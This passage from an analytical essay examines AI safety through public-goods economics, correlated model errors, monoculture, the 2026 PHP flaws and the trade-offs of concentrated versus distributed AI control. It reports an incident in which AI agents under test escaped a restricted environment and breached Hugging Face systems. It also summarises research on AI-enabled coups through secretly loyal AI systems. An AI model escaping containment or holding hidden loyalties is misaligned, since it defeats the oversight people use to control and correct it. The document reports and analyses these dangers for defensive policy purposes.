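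The sketch has a serious gap, because it considers only small changes in the attacker's effort. Diminishing returns to defence mean increasing returns to attack, since each unit of attack removes a more valuable unit of protection than the last. If c/v is 0.1 and d/w is 0.3 in the earlier formula for P, Varian's rule implies that the attacker should give up, leaving a 10% chance of failure. One unit of attack would raise that chance to 27%, a gain of 0.17w for a cost of 0.3w. But 2.3 units would make failure certain, a gain of 0.9w for a cost of 0.69w. A defence that discourages small attacks may therefore still leave an all-out attack worthwhile for anyone with enough resources. The conclusion that an attacker will push only part of the way also fails, because under diminishing returns to defence the attacker would do better by either stopping or going further.

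### How groups behave in experiments

*An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best-Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1987) tested all three rules. When participants contributed in turn, the results strongly confirmed the prediction that free riding would be least common under weakest link and most common under best shot. Coordination was harder when participants made sealed bids at the same time, but they still made some progress towards the ideal.

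Andreoni, Brown and Vesterlund (2002), in *What Makes an Allocation Fair?*, measured how strongly people free ride under the best-shot rule. They had 126 participants from economics courses play in pairs for 14 rounds, changing partners each round. Each pair played a total-effort game with simultaneous choices, a total-effort game in which one player chose first, or a best-shot game in which one player chose first. In each game, theory predicted that one player would pay for everything. When players took turns, it predicted that the first would contribute nothing and earn $1.14, while the second would buy eight units and earn $0.35.

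In the last five rounds, 61% of best-shot games ended exactly as predicted, compared with 17% of total-effort games in which players took turns and 1% of those in which they chose simultaneously. Andreoni and colleagues attribute the difference to fairness, arguing that people depart from the selfish outcome when doing so makes the payoffs more equal and helps the player who is worse off. A small contribution from the first player reduces the other's burden under total effort, but achieves nothing under best shot unless it is the largest. If AI companies behave similarly, they may share the cost of cumulative work but leave an expensive breakthrough to someone else.

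The evidence on weakest-link goods is less favourable to Hirshleifer. In a standard version of the game, each player picks a whole number k from 1 to 7 and earns

0.6 + 0.2m − 0.1k

where m is the lowest number that anyone in the group picks. If everyone picks 7, they each earn 1.3, and if everyone picks 1, they each earn 0.7. Someone who picks 7 while another player picks 1 earns only 0.1. According to Cartwright and colleagues, pairs do well in such games and groups of three do fairly well, but in larger groups contributions usually fall quickly to the minimum.

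Picking a high number is riskier in a larger group. Suppose a player expects each of the others to pick either 1 or 7. Picking 7 is worthwhile only if the chance that all of them pick 7 is at least one half. With one partner, the player must be at least 50% sure that the partner will pick 7. With three others, the player must be about 79% sure of each one, and with nineteen others, about 96% sure. Hirshleifer expected players to settle on the best equilibrium, but Cornes and Hartley (2007) point out in *Weak links, good shots and other public good games* that experiments have not supported this.

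Making one player's choice public might help the others coordinate. In theory, it solves the problem completely if everyone moves in turn, because each player knows that later players will match a high contribution up to the level they want themselves. Cartwright and colleagues tested a weaker form of leadership in groups of four, in which one player chose publicly and the other three then chose at the same time. Some groups did much better, but contributions stayed low in most, mainly because the leaders contributed too little. In an earlier experiment they cite, a prepared speech by one player worked in pairs but not in groups of ten.

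Developers have more ways to build trust than these players did. They can talk for months, inspect each other's security and sign contracts. Experiments have found that communication before play reduces coordination failure. But talking, inspecting and contracting all become harder as the number of developers grows.

### Weaker links and better shots

Few real protections depend entirely on one person. *Transnational public goods* (Arce and Sandler 2001) studies milder versions of the weakest-link and best-shot rules. With a weaker-link good, the smallest contribution matters most, but larger ones still add something. Their example is protection against computer viruses on a network, where one careful user reduces the danger even if another is careless. With a better-shot good, the largest contribution matters most, but the second largest is still useful. For example, Salk and Sabin each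 developed a polio vaccine, and the world benefited from having both.

In *From weakest-link to best-shot*, a short correction to his original paper, Hirshleifer (1985) uses a weighted sum to describe the cases between total effort and weakest link. The sum ranks contributions from smallest to largest and gives the smaller ones larger weights. If the weights are 1 and 0.5, contributions of 1 and 4 provide 1 + 2 = 3 units of protection. An extra unit of contribution then adds 1 unit of protection if it comes from the smaller contributor, but only 0.5 if it comes from the larger.

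Cornes and Hartley cover the whole range with one formula:

X = (b₁x₁^ρ + … + bₙxₙ^ρ)^(1/ρ)

The b's are weights, and ρ controls how much low or high contributions matter. When ρ is 1, the formula is an ordinary weighted sum. As ρ falls towards minus infinity, X approaches the smallest contribution, and as ρ rises towards infinity, it approaches the largest. For contributions of 1 and 4, each with a weight of 0.5, X is 1.6 when ρ is −1, 2.5 when ρ is 1, and 2.9 when ρ is 2.

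Making a weakest-link good slightly less dependent on the smallest contribution can weaken the incentive to contribute. In one of Arce and Sandler's examples, two countries can each provide up to two units of a weaker-link good at a cost of 2 per unit. If both provide two units, each receives a benefit of 8 and keeps 4 after costs. If one cuts back to a single unit, the benefit falls to 6 and that country still keeps 4, so it gains nothing by cutting back. In a second example, the benefit falls only to 6.5, so the country that cuts back keeps 4.5 and full cooperation is no longer stable. In the only stable outcomes, one country provides a single unit and the other provides nothing. Members of a network therefore have less reason to take precautions when the network can partly compensate for one member's lapse.

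### Sorting AI safety tasks

Work on AI safety includes tasks of all these kinds.

| Task | Closest rule | Effect of more participants |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping dangerous weights secure | Weakest link | Adds places from which the weights can leak |
| Screening requests for misuse | Weaker link | Adds hosts that a refused user can try |
| Finding one particular flaw | Best shot | Raises the chance that somebody finds it |
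| Finding many different flaws | Total effort | Adds to the number found |
| Writing a fix | Better shot | Adds alternatives if the best fix is faulty |
| Installing a fix | Total effort or weaker link | Depends on whether damage can spread |

Keeping weights secure follows the weakest-link rule because a thief needs only one copy. If several developers have models with the same dangerous ability, excellent security at one is of little use after a leak at another. If one developer publishes its model, the others' security can no longer keep the ability from people who want to misuse it, because those people have substitute access, meaning another route to a comparable capability. But if only one company has a model with a dangerous ability, protection depends on that company's security, whatever happens to weaker models elsewhere.

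Screening by strict hosts provides some protection even when another host is lax, because a customer they refuse has to try elsewhere, and each attempt takes time and may attract attention. An open-weight model of equal ability removes much of that protection, although some people lack the computers or skill to run it.

The search for flaws is best-shot for attackers too, since only one of them needs to find a flaw. With more searchers on both sides, the result depends on who finds the flaw first and how quickly defenders can act.

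A single defence can depend on the best performer at one stage and the weakest at the next. Suppose twenty teams each have an independent 10% chance of discovering a fix that fifty hospitals need. The hospitals share a network, so an intruder who enters one can reach them all. Once a fix exists, each hospital has a 99% chance of installing it in time, independently of the others. The chance that at least one team discovers the fix is 88%, and the chance that all fifty hospitals then install it in time is 0.99^50, or 61%. The network is safe with probability 0.88 × 0.61, or about 53%.

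Doubling the number of teams to forty raises this to 60%, and adding more teams can't raise it above 61%. Keeping twenty teams but improving each hospital's reliability from 99% to 99.9% raises it to 84%. If the hospitals were on separate networks, so that a failure at one left the others unharmed, the original twenty teams would protect 87% of hospitals on average. If installation is the bottleneck, open models could make it much easier to find fixes and still do little for safety. They could also help with installation, for example by letting a small hospital automate its maintenance, which would help the shared network more than another team of researchers would.

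### A public-goods classification of AI safety

Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues apply the three rules to international policy in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2025). They class jointly developing standards for safety assessment as an aggregate effort, and compare it with regulating chemicals that damage the ozone layer, which needed broad participation. They apply the weakest-link rule to basic safety capabilities and monitoring, which they want in every jurisdiction that develops or deploys AI, because unsafe development anywhere could endanger everyone. Their best-shot examples are fundamental advances in making models robust and in formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a system meets a specification. They suggest concentrating resources on such problems and sharing the solutions globally.

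Some of these assignments are debatable. Writing a good safety test looks more like a better-shot task, because everyone can use the best test available. Broad participation matters more when countries adopt and enforce the test, because one country with lax rules can weaken protection for the rest. Blomquist and colleagues themselves warn of "regulatory flight", in which developers move to places with lighter rules.

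The weakest-link category may also be too broad. Blomquist and colleagues note that most risks may originate in a handful of countries, even though the consequences could affect everyone. If only a few developers can build the most dangerous models, protection at those developers matters far more than monitoring everywhere AI is used. Blomquist and colleagues also acknowledge that a framework that makes safety everyone's responsibility could make the leading developers and governments less accountable. Publishing the most capable models openly would strengthen the case for the broad category, because the weak link could then be in many more places.

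Sharing a best-shot discovery can also be harder than the classification suggests. Blomquist and colleagues describe a "safety-capability paradox", in which work that makes AI safer may also make it more capable. Better methods for understanding a model's internal workings, for example, could improve oversight but also help someone build a riskier system. Monitoring tools, testing protocols and incident procedures are easier to separate from capability, so developers can share them more freely. For work that is harder to separate, Blomquist and colleagues suggest trusted intermediaries or selective disclosure, which would let others adopt the main safety methods without getting the sensitive details.

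### Standards, subsidies and liability

Minimum standards suit weakest-link goods because they raise the lowest level of effort, which determines everyone's protection. To protect model weights, a standard would have to cover every developer whose model has a given dangerous ability. A minimum standard would do little for a best-shot good, because requiring twenty companies to each spend a small amount on a difficult research problem could produce twenty inadequate efforts, when one well-funded team might have solved it.

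Subsidies should likewise go to different recipients under each rule. For a weakest-link good, a strong participant may gain more by paying for a weaker one's protection than by improving its own. In the two-firm example, A could pay 0.1 towards each unit of effort B makes beyond its usual level. Further improvement would then cost each firm 0.2 per unit, and both would choose the ideal reliability of 80% instead of 70%. Each would gain 0.1 in expected benefit for an extra cost of about 0.08. For a best-shot good, money should go to whoever is most likely to succeed, or to several teams with different approaches if nobody knows who that is. Cornes and Hartley show that transfers in best-shot games can leave everyone better off and settle who will do the work.

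Liability must be designed more carefully, because compensation changes the behaviour of victims as well as of those who cause harm. Varian showed that under total effort, a fine equal to everyone else's losses produces the ideal result if it falls on the agent who can prevent failure most cheaply. If firm A had to pay 1, the value of B's loss, whenever the system failed, A would keep adding effort until reliability reached 95%. The fine could go to B as compensation. B would then have no reason to take care, but under total effort the ideal result does not require B's care. Varian warns that in practice very generous compensation could encourage people to seek injury, and that each failure could attract many plaintiffs.

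Under weakest link, full compensation would leave the whole system unprotected, because B would neglect its own protection. Varian therefore recommends a negligence rule, in which a court sets a standard of due care and only a firm that falls short of it pays for the other's losses. Suppose the court sets the standard at the effort that gives 80% reliability. While B is below that level, another unit of effort saves it more than 0.4 in expected losses and damages and costs only 0.3, so B keeps adding effort until it meets the standard. Neither firm has a reason to exceed the standard, and it gives them a common target among the many levels at which they could settle.

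These results assume that the agent at fault can pay. If A could pay only 0.2 of B's loss of 1, the fine under total effort would raise reliability from 90% to about 92%, well short of the ideal 95%. An AI company facing damages far larger than its assets would have a similarly weak incentive, so liability is a poor substitute for safety requirements that apply before a catastrophe. With open weights, a court may also be unable to identify whoever modified or misused a downloaded copy, and that person may have little money. Making someone pay may then require holding the original developer to a standard of care when it releases the model.

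## Shared flaws and concentrated control

The calculations about developers and hospitals relied on the independence premise, that each one succeeds or fails on its own. Independence is easy to overestimate, because actors who have never met can still rely on the same model, code or supplier. Concentration, meaning control of the most capable AI by a few companies or governments, also makes many people depend on one thing, so any assessment of it must account for shared failures too.

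### How correlation limits averaging

Suppose n outcomes each have variance σ², and any two of them have correlation ρ. A correlation of 0 means that the outcomes are unrelated, and 1 means that they always move together. The variance of the total contains σ² once for each outcome and ρσ² once for each ordered pair, so it equals

nσ² + n(n − 1)ρσ²

Dividing by n² gives the variance of the average:

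σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

When ρ is 0, this reduces to σ²/n, as with the drivers. When ρ is positive, the second term shrinks as n grows but the first does not, so the variance never falls below ρσ² however many actors there are. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) uses the same structure for language models' errors. Each model's error has a part shared by all the models, weighted by √ρ, and a part unique to that model, weighted by √(1 − ρ). Averaging over many models cancels the unique parts and leaves the shared one.

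Even a small correlation between drivers' losses makes the insurer's average loss much less predictable. If icy winters give the losses of any two of the 10,000 drivers a correlation of 0.01, the standard deviation of the average loss rises from $8.72 to about $88, and adding drivers cannot bring it below $87. The range within two standard deviations of the $200 mean is then about $25 to $375, so a premium of $230 leaves the insurer exposed to a loss in any bad winter.

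Statisticians often express the loss as an effective number of independent actors:

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

With ρ at 0.01, the 10,000 drivers are equivalent to 99 independent ones, and a pool of any size is equivalent to at most 1/ρ, or 100.

### A million users of one model

Suppose a million people each run a copy of the same model. Every year, each person has an independent 1% chance of a serious failure through their own mistake, and there is a 1% chance that someone discovers a flaw in the model that makes every copy fail. In 99 years out of 100, about 10,000 users have a failure, and in the remaining year all million do.

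The correlation between any two users in this example is about 0.5, so averaging over the million users reduces variance only about as much as averaging over two independent ones. Averaging over a billion would reduce it by about the same amount. The effects of users' different aims and instructions can average out, but the flaw's effects do not, because the flaw is in the weights that all users share.

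Correlation makes some dangers worse and reduces others. Independence makes a general failure rarer but partial failures more frequent, as with the twenty hospital suppliers, so a society that can tolerate scattered failures should want independence. But when a single failure is enough for catastrophe, independence increases the danger, as it did when any one of the five judges could act.

### Do different models make different mistakes?

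Using several companies' models should help if the models err in different ways. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined this with more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one public leaderboard, 71 models had answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When both models in a pair were wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with about 33% if they had chosen among the wrong options at random. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice.

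Models shared more errors when they came from the same company or had the same architecture. More accurate models also shared more errors, even when different companies made them. On the first leaderboard, a one-standard-deviation rise in one model's accuracy was associated with about five percentage points more agreement, compared with two points for coming from the same company.

Models can choose the same wrong answer more often than random choice would predict because some wrong answers are more plausible than others. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that accurate models may choose wrong answers that are close to correct, and that some questions are harder. Part of the correlation may therefore reflect the questions rather than any shared component. The cause matters little to someone relying on several models to catch each other's mistakes.

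Developers often have language models judge which of two answers is better, and treat agreement among several judges as strong evidence. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) studied such judges in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*. The table gives results for 400 pairs of answers. The ten open-weight judges are five small models, each with two styles of prompt. The vote column counts ties as wrong.

| Panel | Average accuracy | Error correlation | Effective number of judges | Accuracy of majority vote |
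|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten open-weight judges | 63% | 0.18 | 3.8 | 60% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93% |
| Those three and three Gemini models | 89% | 0.44 | 1.9 | 90% |
| The six frontier models and five open-weight judges | 78% | 0.19 | 3.8 | 92% |

GPT, Claude and Grok come from three competing companies, but together they count as only 1.4 independent judges. If models from other companies were equally correlated (0.56), even an unlimited number would count as only 1/0.56, or about 1.8, independent judges. The correlation among the frontier models hardly changed after adjusting for how difficult the small models found each pair. Adding the small models to the frontier ones doubled the effective number of judges, because the two groups shared few errors. But the three frontier models voting alone were still the most accurate, so the added diversity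 did not make up for the small models' lower accuracy.

A majority vote of several models can be less accurate than the best single model. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84% of questions, while the best single model was right on 91%. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 independent models, each right only 75% of the time, would have been right on 98% of questions.

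At least one of the 15 models still gave the right answer on 98% of the questions, but voting could not identify it. This matters for safety work because some answers are easy to check. If a model reports a flaw in a program, an engineer can test whether the flaw is real, so one correct model out of 15 is enough. Diverse models are therefore more useful for finding flaws than for settling questions by vote.

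Asking one model many times does not solve the problem either. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested small models on estimating unfamiliar quantities. The errors in one model's repeated answers varied independently around that model's typical error, so averaging the answers removed the variation but left the typical error. Different models' typical errors had a correlation of about 0.65 by the measures least sensitive to extreme cases.

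Choosing models for their diversity has had only weak results so far. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026), the most diverse groups of models gave the same wrong answer slightly less often than equally capable groups, but the intervals around the difference included zero.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture* (2026) provides some evidence on the other side. It examined code from data-science contests and found that AI assistants had made programmers' style more uniform (many more programs now use 42 as an arbitrary starting value, for example) but had not made their solutions more alike. Similar-looking output is therefore weak evidence of a shared flaw. All of these experiments concern exam questions, estimates or ordinary code, and nobody has measured how strongly dangerous failures are correlated across models.

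### Algorithmic monoculture

Researchers call it "algorithmic monoculture" when many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. The name comes from farming, where one disease can destroy a whole harvest if every field has the same crop. As *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (2026) recounts, Kleinberg and Raghavan proved in 2021 that everyone can end up worse off by adopting the same algorithm, even if it is better than any alternative each of them has.

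For example, two hospitals might each choose between a popular system with a 3% chance of failing in a given year and a less popular one with a 4% chance of failing, independently of any other system. A hospital that considers only its own patients buys the popular system. If both do, there is a 3% chance that they fail together. If they had bought two different, independent systems with a 4% chance of failure each, that chance would be 0.16%. For a city that can manage with one hospital closed but not both, the hospitals' individually sensible choices make a disaster about nineteen times more likely.

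People might try to differ from one another if they were rewarded for it, but language models may not. *When Shippers Become Algorithms* cites a 2026 experiment by Ballestero and colleagues, in which models playing coordination games remained as similar as before even when the payoffs rewarded divergence, while human players in the same position differentiated themselves.

Critics of the theory include one of its founders. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) consider the complaint that when firms share an algorithm, an applicant rejected by one will be rejected by all. They point out that if the number of jobs is fixed, the number of people without jobs is fixed too. If three candidates are ranked at random for two vacancies, each has a one in three chance of being left out, whether or not the firms share a ranking. A shared algorithm also makes discrimination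 easier to find and correct. But they accept that several equally good algorithms pool information better than one.

This defence works for hiring because one person's loss is another's gain. When shared software has a flaw, a failure at one hospital does not protect another. The experiment by Kim and colleagues shows how much it matters whether losses are offset in this way. They simulated 20 firms that each interview the top quarter of applicants. If the firms ranked people independently, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. But when the number of jobs was fixed and applicants could choose among offers, the applicants who were hired got jobs they liked better if all the firms used one model.

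### The PHP flaws of October 2026

PHP is a free programming language behind an estimated 70% of websites. On 21 October 2026, its maintainers released emergency fixes for two critical flaws that could let an outsider run programs on a web server without logging in (The PHP Foundation, 2026, *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security*). Governments and companies took websites offline while they updated (Ortutay, 2026, *Some websites go dark as operators address an AI-detected flaw*). Millions of website owners shared this weakness, even though they had made almost all their other decisions separately.

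*PHP had a rough week for security* (Whittaker, 2026) reports that researchers had noticed several bugs in PHP in 2024, but nobody fixed them because they seemed impossible to exploit. In 2026 a security team called Calif used AI to show that they were exploitable. *PHP2Shell* (Constantin, 2026) reports OpenAI's statement that frontier AI had found the flaws before attackers did. The first attempts to exploit them came on 17 October, four days before the public fixes, and many servers ran outdated versions, according to *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026).

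The mass break-ins that many experts expected did not follow at once. SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* reports that by 26 October one laboratory had recorded more than 50,000 attempts from over 600 addresses in 70 countries, and another researcher had seen 35 attacks succeed against decoy servers he had set up to be easy targets. But there was no public report of widespread exploitation. The variety of server configurations probably gave some protection even though the software was the same, because an attack that works on one server may fail on another with different settings.

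For months before the announcement, the researchers and maintainers had quietly worked to get fixes to the largest web hosting companies, which run much of the internet's server space. Whittaker credits this coordination, but also luck, because the flaws were difficult to exploit. The protection relied on two forms of concentration, a small group of people who kept a secret and a few large operators who could repair many websites at once. The millions of smaller servers outside this effort were likely to remain vulnerable.

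The danger continued after October. On 4 November Ferreira (2026), in *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago*, reported that a new multi-step attack was "ravaging" servers. Later that month another flaw reopened the same route of attack, according to Arghire's *phpAfterShell Vulnerability Revives PHP2Shell's Attack Path* (2026). Even so, Irei (2026), in *PHP2Shell postmortem*, asked in December whether the alarm had been an overreaction. This near miss shows that having many owners gives no protection against a flaw they all share, though one case cannot establish how often such flaws lead to disaster.

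### Many owners of one model

Publishing a model's weights increases the number of people who control copies, but those copies share most of their flaws. A flaw in a hosted model also reaches every customer, but the host can fix it for everyone at once. Each holder of a downloaded copy has to fix it separately, and anyone who has modified the old version may have to redo their changes on the new one.

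Owners could in principle make their copies differ by training them further. Hossain and colleagues found some evidence of how much this helps by training two copies of a small Qwen model in the same way, changing only the random numbers. The copies' errors had a correlation of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models, and adding the second copy raised the panel's effective number by only 0.11. Training with different data and aims might make copies differ more, but they would still start from the same weights.

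Diversity helps most when developers train models separately, users can switch between them quickly, and no single failure is catastrophic. Diversity does not have to reduce accuracy. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) describes the "Rashomon effect", in which many models for the same task are equally accurate overall but give different results for individual cases. A hospital group could use two such models and have staff examine the cases where the results differ.

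That arrangement needs two models but only one owner. Hedden and Raghavan similarly argue that a single system built from many different algorithms could do at least as well as the same algorithms under separate control, although they doubt that such a system is practical. Having different owners serves a different purpose, which is to let more than one person refuse, object or offer an alternative. This matters most when the danger comes from whoever is in charge.

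### Accidents inside leading laboratories

A company that keeps its best models to itself still has to test them, and the tests can go wrong. Between 9 and 13 July 2026 an AI agent broke into Hugging Face, which hosts a large public collection of AI models. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported unauthorised access to some internal datasets and several credentials, but no evidence that anyone had tampered with public models. Hugging Face did not know who was responsible.

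OpenAI identified its own models as the source five days later, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. DW reported that the models had escaped from an environment with limited internet access, where OpenAI was testing their hacking ability. Most of the agent's 17,600 actions failed, according to Fortune (2026), but the agent could keep trying until something worked. OpenAI's technical report concludes that the safeguards in its commercial products, which the models in the laboratory lacked, would have recognised the activity as unsafe.

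In the same report, OpenAI sets out a plan that includes network and access protections across all of its research, regular automated security tests, closer monitoring and a more centralised process for responding to incidents.

The breach mainly supports outside inspection and protecting internal models at least as well as public ones. It also weakens the claim that keeping AI in a few hands makes it safe, but it does not show that spreading AI more widely would be safer, since each extra laboratory is another place where an accident can start. It does show the value of capable defenders elsewhere, since Hugging Face detected and analysed the intrusion largely with its own AI.

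### Theft and single points of failure

Concentrating AI development in one project makes theft less likely for a given level of effort by the thief. There are fewer targets, and the project can spend its whole security budget on one set of weights, whereas five projects would all have to keep their weights safe. But a sole project also attracts more effort, because a thief gains little from stealing a model when many people already have comparable ones. A successful theft is also more damaging, since the thief becomes the project's only rival and nobody else has a model of equal ability to defend themselves with.

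A sole supplier is also a single point of failure, as the signatories of the July 2026 letter argued. An outage, a faulty update or a bad decision by its managers would reach every institution that depended on it. Having one owner instead of a million therefore doesn't remove the risk of a shared flaw.

### Seizing power with AI

The most serious danger of concentrated control is that someone uses AI to take power and keep it permanently. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) examines how a small group could seize power with systems that surpass the best human experts in areas such as weapons development, strategic planning and hacking. Leaders of AI projects, heads of state and military officials are the most likely to attempt this, and they could succeed even in an established democracy.

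Davidson and colleagues identify three ways AI would make coups easier. Leaders could make an AI workforce loyal to themselves alone. Someone could build hidden loyalties into AI systems that other people then adopt. Or a few people could have exclusive access to the most useful capabilities and gain a lead that nobody else can match.

A coup normally needs many people to cooperate, and any of them might refuse. Suppose a plot requires twenty officers, each of whom would independently obey with probability 80%. The chance that all twenty obey is about 1.2%. If twenty copies of one AI system replaced the officers, and the system had the same 80% chance of obeying, the copies would all obey or all refuse, so the chance that all twenty obey would be 80%. An AI workforce could therefore remove the safeguard that independent human subordinates provide, which few people designed.

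Buying from several suppliers can restore some of this protection. Suppose an army uses three AI systems, each with a 5% chance of being secretly loyal to the same plotters, who need at least two of the systems to succeed. Their chance of success is 0.7% if the loyalties are independent, but 5% if all three systems are versions of one compromised model. Davidson and colleagues therefore recommend that governments buy AI for critical systems from multiple independent providers. They also want AI projects to audit systems for secret loyalties, enforce rules against misuse and share frontier systems with multiple stakeholders.

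Sharing access with multiple stakeholders is much narrower than publishing weights. A legislature, a court and several agencies could use a frontier model while it stayed on guarded servers. Davidson and colleagues also distinguish concentration between AI projects from concentration within them. Having five rival companies does not prevent concentrated control if one executive at the leading company can secretly direct its best model. In that case, internal rules and divided authority may help more than adding a sixth competitor.

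Nobody has attempted such a coup, so the estimate of this danger rests on argument. A coup of this kind would depend on AI becoming able to replace soldiers, officials and hackers, and on opponents lacking similar help. If one succeeded, the correctability premise would fail, because people have often overthrown rulers whose soldiers stopped obeying, and a loyal AI workforce would make that less likely.

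### Surveillance to prevent misuse

Keeping AI in few hands also requires enforcement. Authorities might have to monitor who trains large models, who holds copies and what people ask the models to do. Bostrom proposed much broader surveillance as a remedy for a world in which individuals can destroy civilisation. The people who controlled that surveillance would have a powerful tool for finding and stopping their opponents.

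Rare threats make the problem worse. If one person in a million wants to destroy civilisation, the rate used earlier, there are about 8,000 such people worldwide. Suppose a monitoring system identifies 99% of them and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else. It would flag about 7,900 dangerous people and 8 million harmless ones, so about one in a thousand of those flagged would be dangerous. Acting on the results would require the power to investigate or detain millions of innocent people. A government with that power could more easily stay in office without the public's consent.

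Checking customers who order synthetic DNA, or inspecting a few very large data centres, is less intrusive than reading everyone's conversations with AI because it involves far fewer people. The case for restriction is therefore strongest when controls can be limited to a few people or facilities. Once a capable model runs on ordinary computers, restricting it requires much more surveillance, which is a reason to decide on any restrictions before the model is released.

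### One large basket and many small ones

The theorem about putting everything in one basket assumed a fixed exposure, but the number of AI holders affects both the amount and the kind of danger. A rough model with invented figures can show how two kinds of danger trade off. Suppose that over some period a sole holder, or someone inside the organisation, has a 10% chance of seizing lasting power, and that with k equal holders this chance falls to 10%/k because the others resist. Each holder also has an independent 0.4% chance of a catastrophic accident or leak.

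| Number of holders | Seizure of power | At least one accident or leak | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0.4% | 10.4% |
| 5 | 2% | 2.0% | 4.0% |
| 20 | 0.5% | 7.7% | 8.2% |
| 1,000 | 0.01% | 98% | 98% |

When the risks are small, the sum is lowest when k is the square root of the ratio of the first risk to the second, which here is √(0.10/0.004), or 5. The best number would double to 10 if each holder were a quarter as risky, and fall to two or three if a sole holder were a quarter as likely to seize power.

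Both sides could challenge these assumptions. An advocate of open models could say that an ordinary user is far less likely than a laboratory to cause a catastrophe, and that wide access strengthens defences, so the 0.4% should fall as k rises. If it halved each time k doubled, the accident column would hardly change and more holders would always be better. An advocate of concentration could reply that the risk of seizure falls as k rises only if the holders are comparable. Five companies under one government, or one company far ahead of four others, may behave more like a single holder.

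The model does show why the danger of one extreme does not establish that the other is safe. The evidence about coups mainly supports moving from one holder to five, which is a different policy from moving from five to a thousand.

### One project, several, or no central owner

Supporters of a single project, perhaps run by a government or a group of governments, want to end the race between developers. A project without close rivals could delay a dangerous training run without losing its lead. It could bring the best safety researchers together, and inspectors would have one place to visit. It would also avoid the unilateralist's curse, at least within the countries that joined, because no company could release what another had withheld.

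These advantages depend on the project's leaders using their freedom well. The leaders could instead hide accidents, ignore critics or direct the system for their own ends, and an unhappy employee would have nowhere else to do the same work. A national project might not end the race, since a rival state could respond with its own.

Having several projects gives customers and governments an alternative and makes it possible to compare each developer's claims with the others'. Competitors can test each other's models and notice when one behaves strangely. But more projects also mean more places for leaks and accidents, and more pressure on careful developers to keep up with careless ones. Common safety rules can reduce that pressure, but only if they cover every project near the frontier. The correlation of 0.56 between frontier judges also suggests that three companies provide less technical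 diversity than their number implies, though they could still be a considerable check on each other's leaders.

Ben Goertzel, a computer scientist and the founder of the SingularityNET network, goes further and argues for decentralised development. On this network, independent developers offer AI services to each other and to customers, using a blockchain to record transactions. Goertzel wants human-level AI to emerge from systems like this, which no company or government owns, so that its benefits and direction do not depend on a small elite.

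This directly addresses the fear of a coup by a project's owner. It addresses accidents and misuse less well, and its effect on them depends largely on what the developers decentralise. If many participants must agree before a system takes a dangerous step, decentralisation works like the majority vote among the five judges. If each participant can run the system alone, it works like the rule under which any one judge may act. Participants could also come to rely on one popular model or a few suppliers of computing power, which would bring back both the shared flaw and the concentrated control.

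Stopping such a system would also be harder. A company that controls all the computers in a training run can halt it with one decision, but if no single participant could switch off the network, its members would have to agree on a pause. Those who doubted the danger or profited from the system would have reason to refuse.

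## Time to respond: defenders' access and warning from smaller disasters

The correctability premise is that people can repair losses and learn from them before something worse happens. For AI, this depends partly on whether defenders can put a capable model to use before attackers get one as good. It also depends on whether small disasters come before large ones, and whether a warning is still useful after a developer publishes a model's weights.

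### Whom a restriction delays

Withholding a dangerous model delays only people who lack substitute access. Developers who do so often say that they are giving defenders time to prepare, but a state intelligence agency may be able to steal the weights or use a foreign model, while the volunteers who maintain a free program have to wait for permission. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) presents a mathematical model of this problem.

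The model has three groups: sophisticated attackers, who will look for a substitute if they have to; opportunistic attackers, who act only if access is easy; and many scattered defenders. The developer can keep the AI on its own servers, give selected defenders a head start before publishing the weights, publish them immediately with safeguards, or publish them immediately with almost none.

If the developer keeps the model on its servers, sophisticated attackers and defenders each find an adequate substitute after a random delay. At a constant rate of λ per year, the chance of finding one within t years is 1 − e^(−λt), and the average wait is 1/λ years. Commey's baseline rates are 0.95 a year for attackers and 0.70 for defenders, so attackers wait 1.05 years on average and defenders 1.43 years. After one year, 61% of attackers and 50% of defenders have a substitute. With one attacker and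 one defender, the attacker finds a substitute first with probability 0.95/(0.95 + 0.70), or 58%.

To compare the groups over the whole future, Commey discounts later years at a rate ρ of 0.35, which makes a year of access worth about 30% less if it comes a year later. A group with rate λ then has access for a fraction

λ/(λ + ρ)

of all discounted time. That is 73% for attackers and 67% for defenders. Because the fraction rises with λ, restriction gives sophisticated attackers an advantage exactly when they find substitutes faster than defenders do.

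Publishing the weights gives everyone the model at once. Its value to a group at time t is the model's usefulness, q, multiplied by the chance that the group would still have lacked a substitute:

q · e^(−λt)

If the model is equally useful to everyone (q = 1), publication adds 0.39 to sophisticated attackers' expected capability after one year and 0.50 to defenders', which supports the advocates of open weights. But it adds nearly 1 to opportunistic attackers' expected capability, because they have almost no other routes. The result for sophisticated attackers also depends on which side would gain the capability faster without publication. If these attackers' rate were 0.2 and defenders' were 1.5, publication would add 0.82 for the attackers and only 0.22 for defenders.

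### What can reverse the ranking

An access advantage for attackers does not by itself make publication the better policy. In a simplified version of the model, Commey compares publication with control as attackers get faster. Faster attackers always strengthen the case for publication, because control then prevents less. Suppose attackers could never find a substitute, and let θ be the amount by which control would then beat publication, as a fraction of all the harm those attackers would do if they had the model from the start. Publication becomes better once their rate exceeds

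ρθ/(1 − θ)

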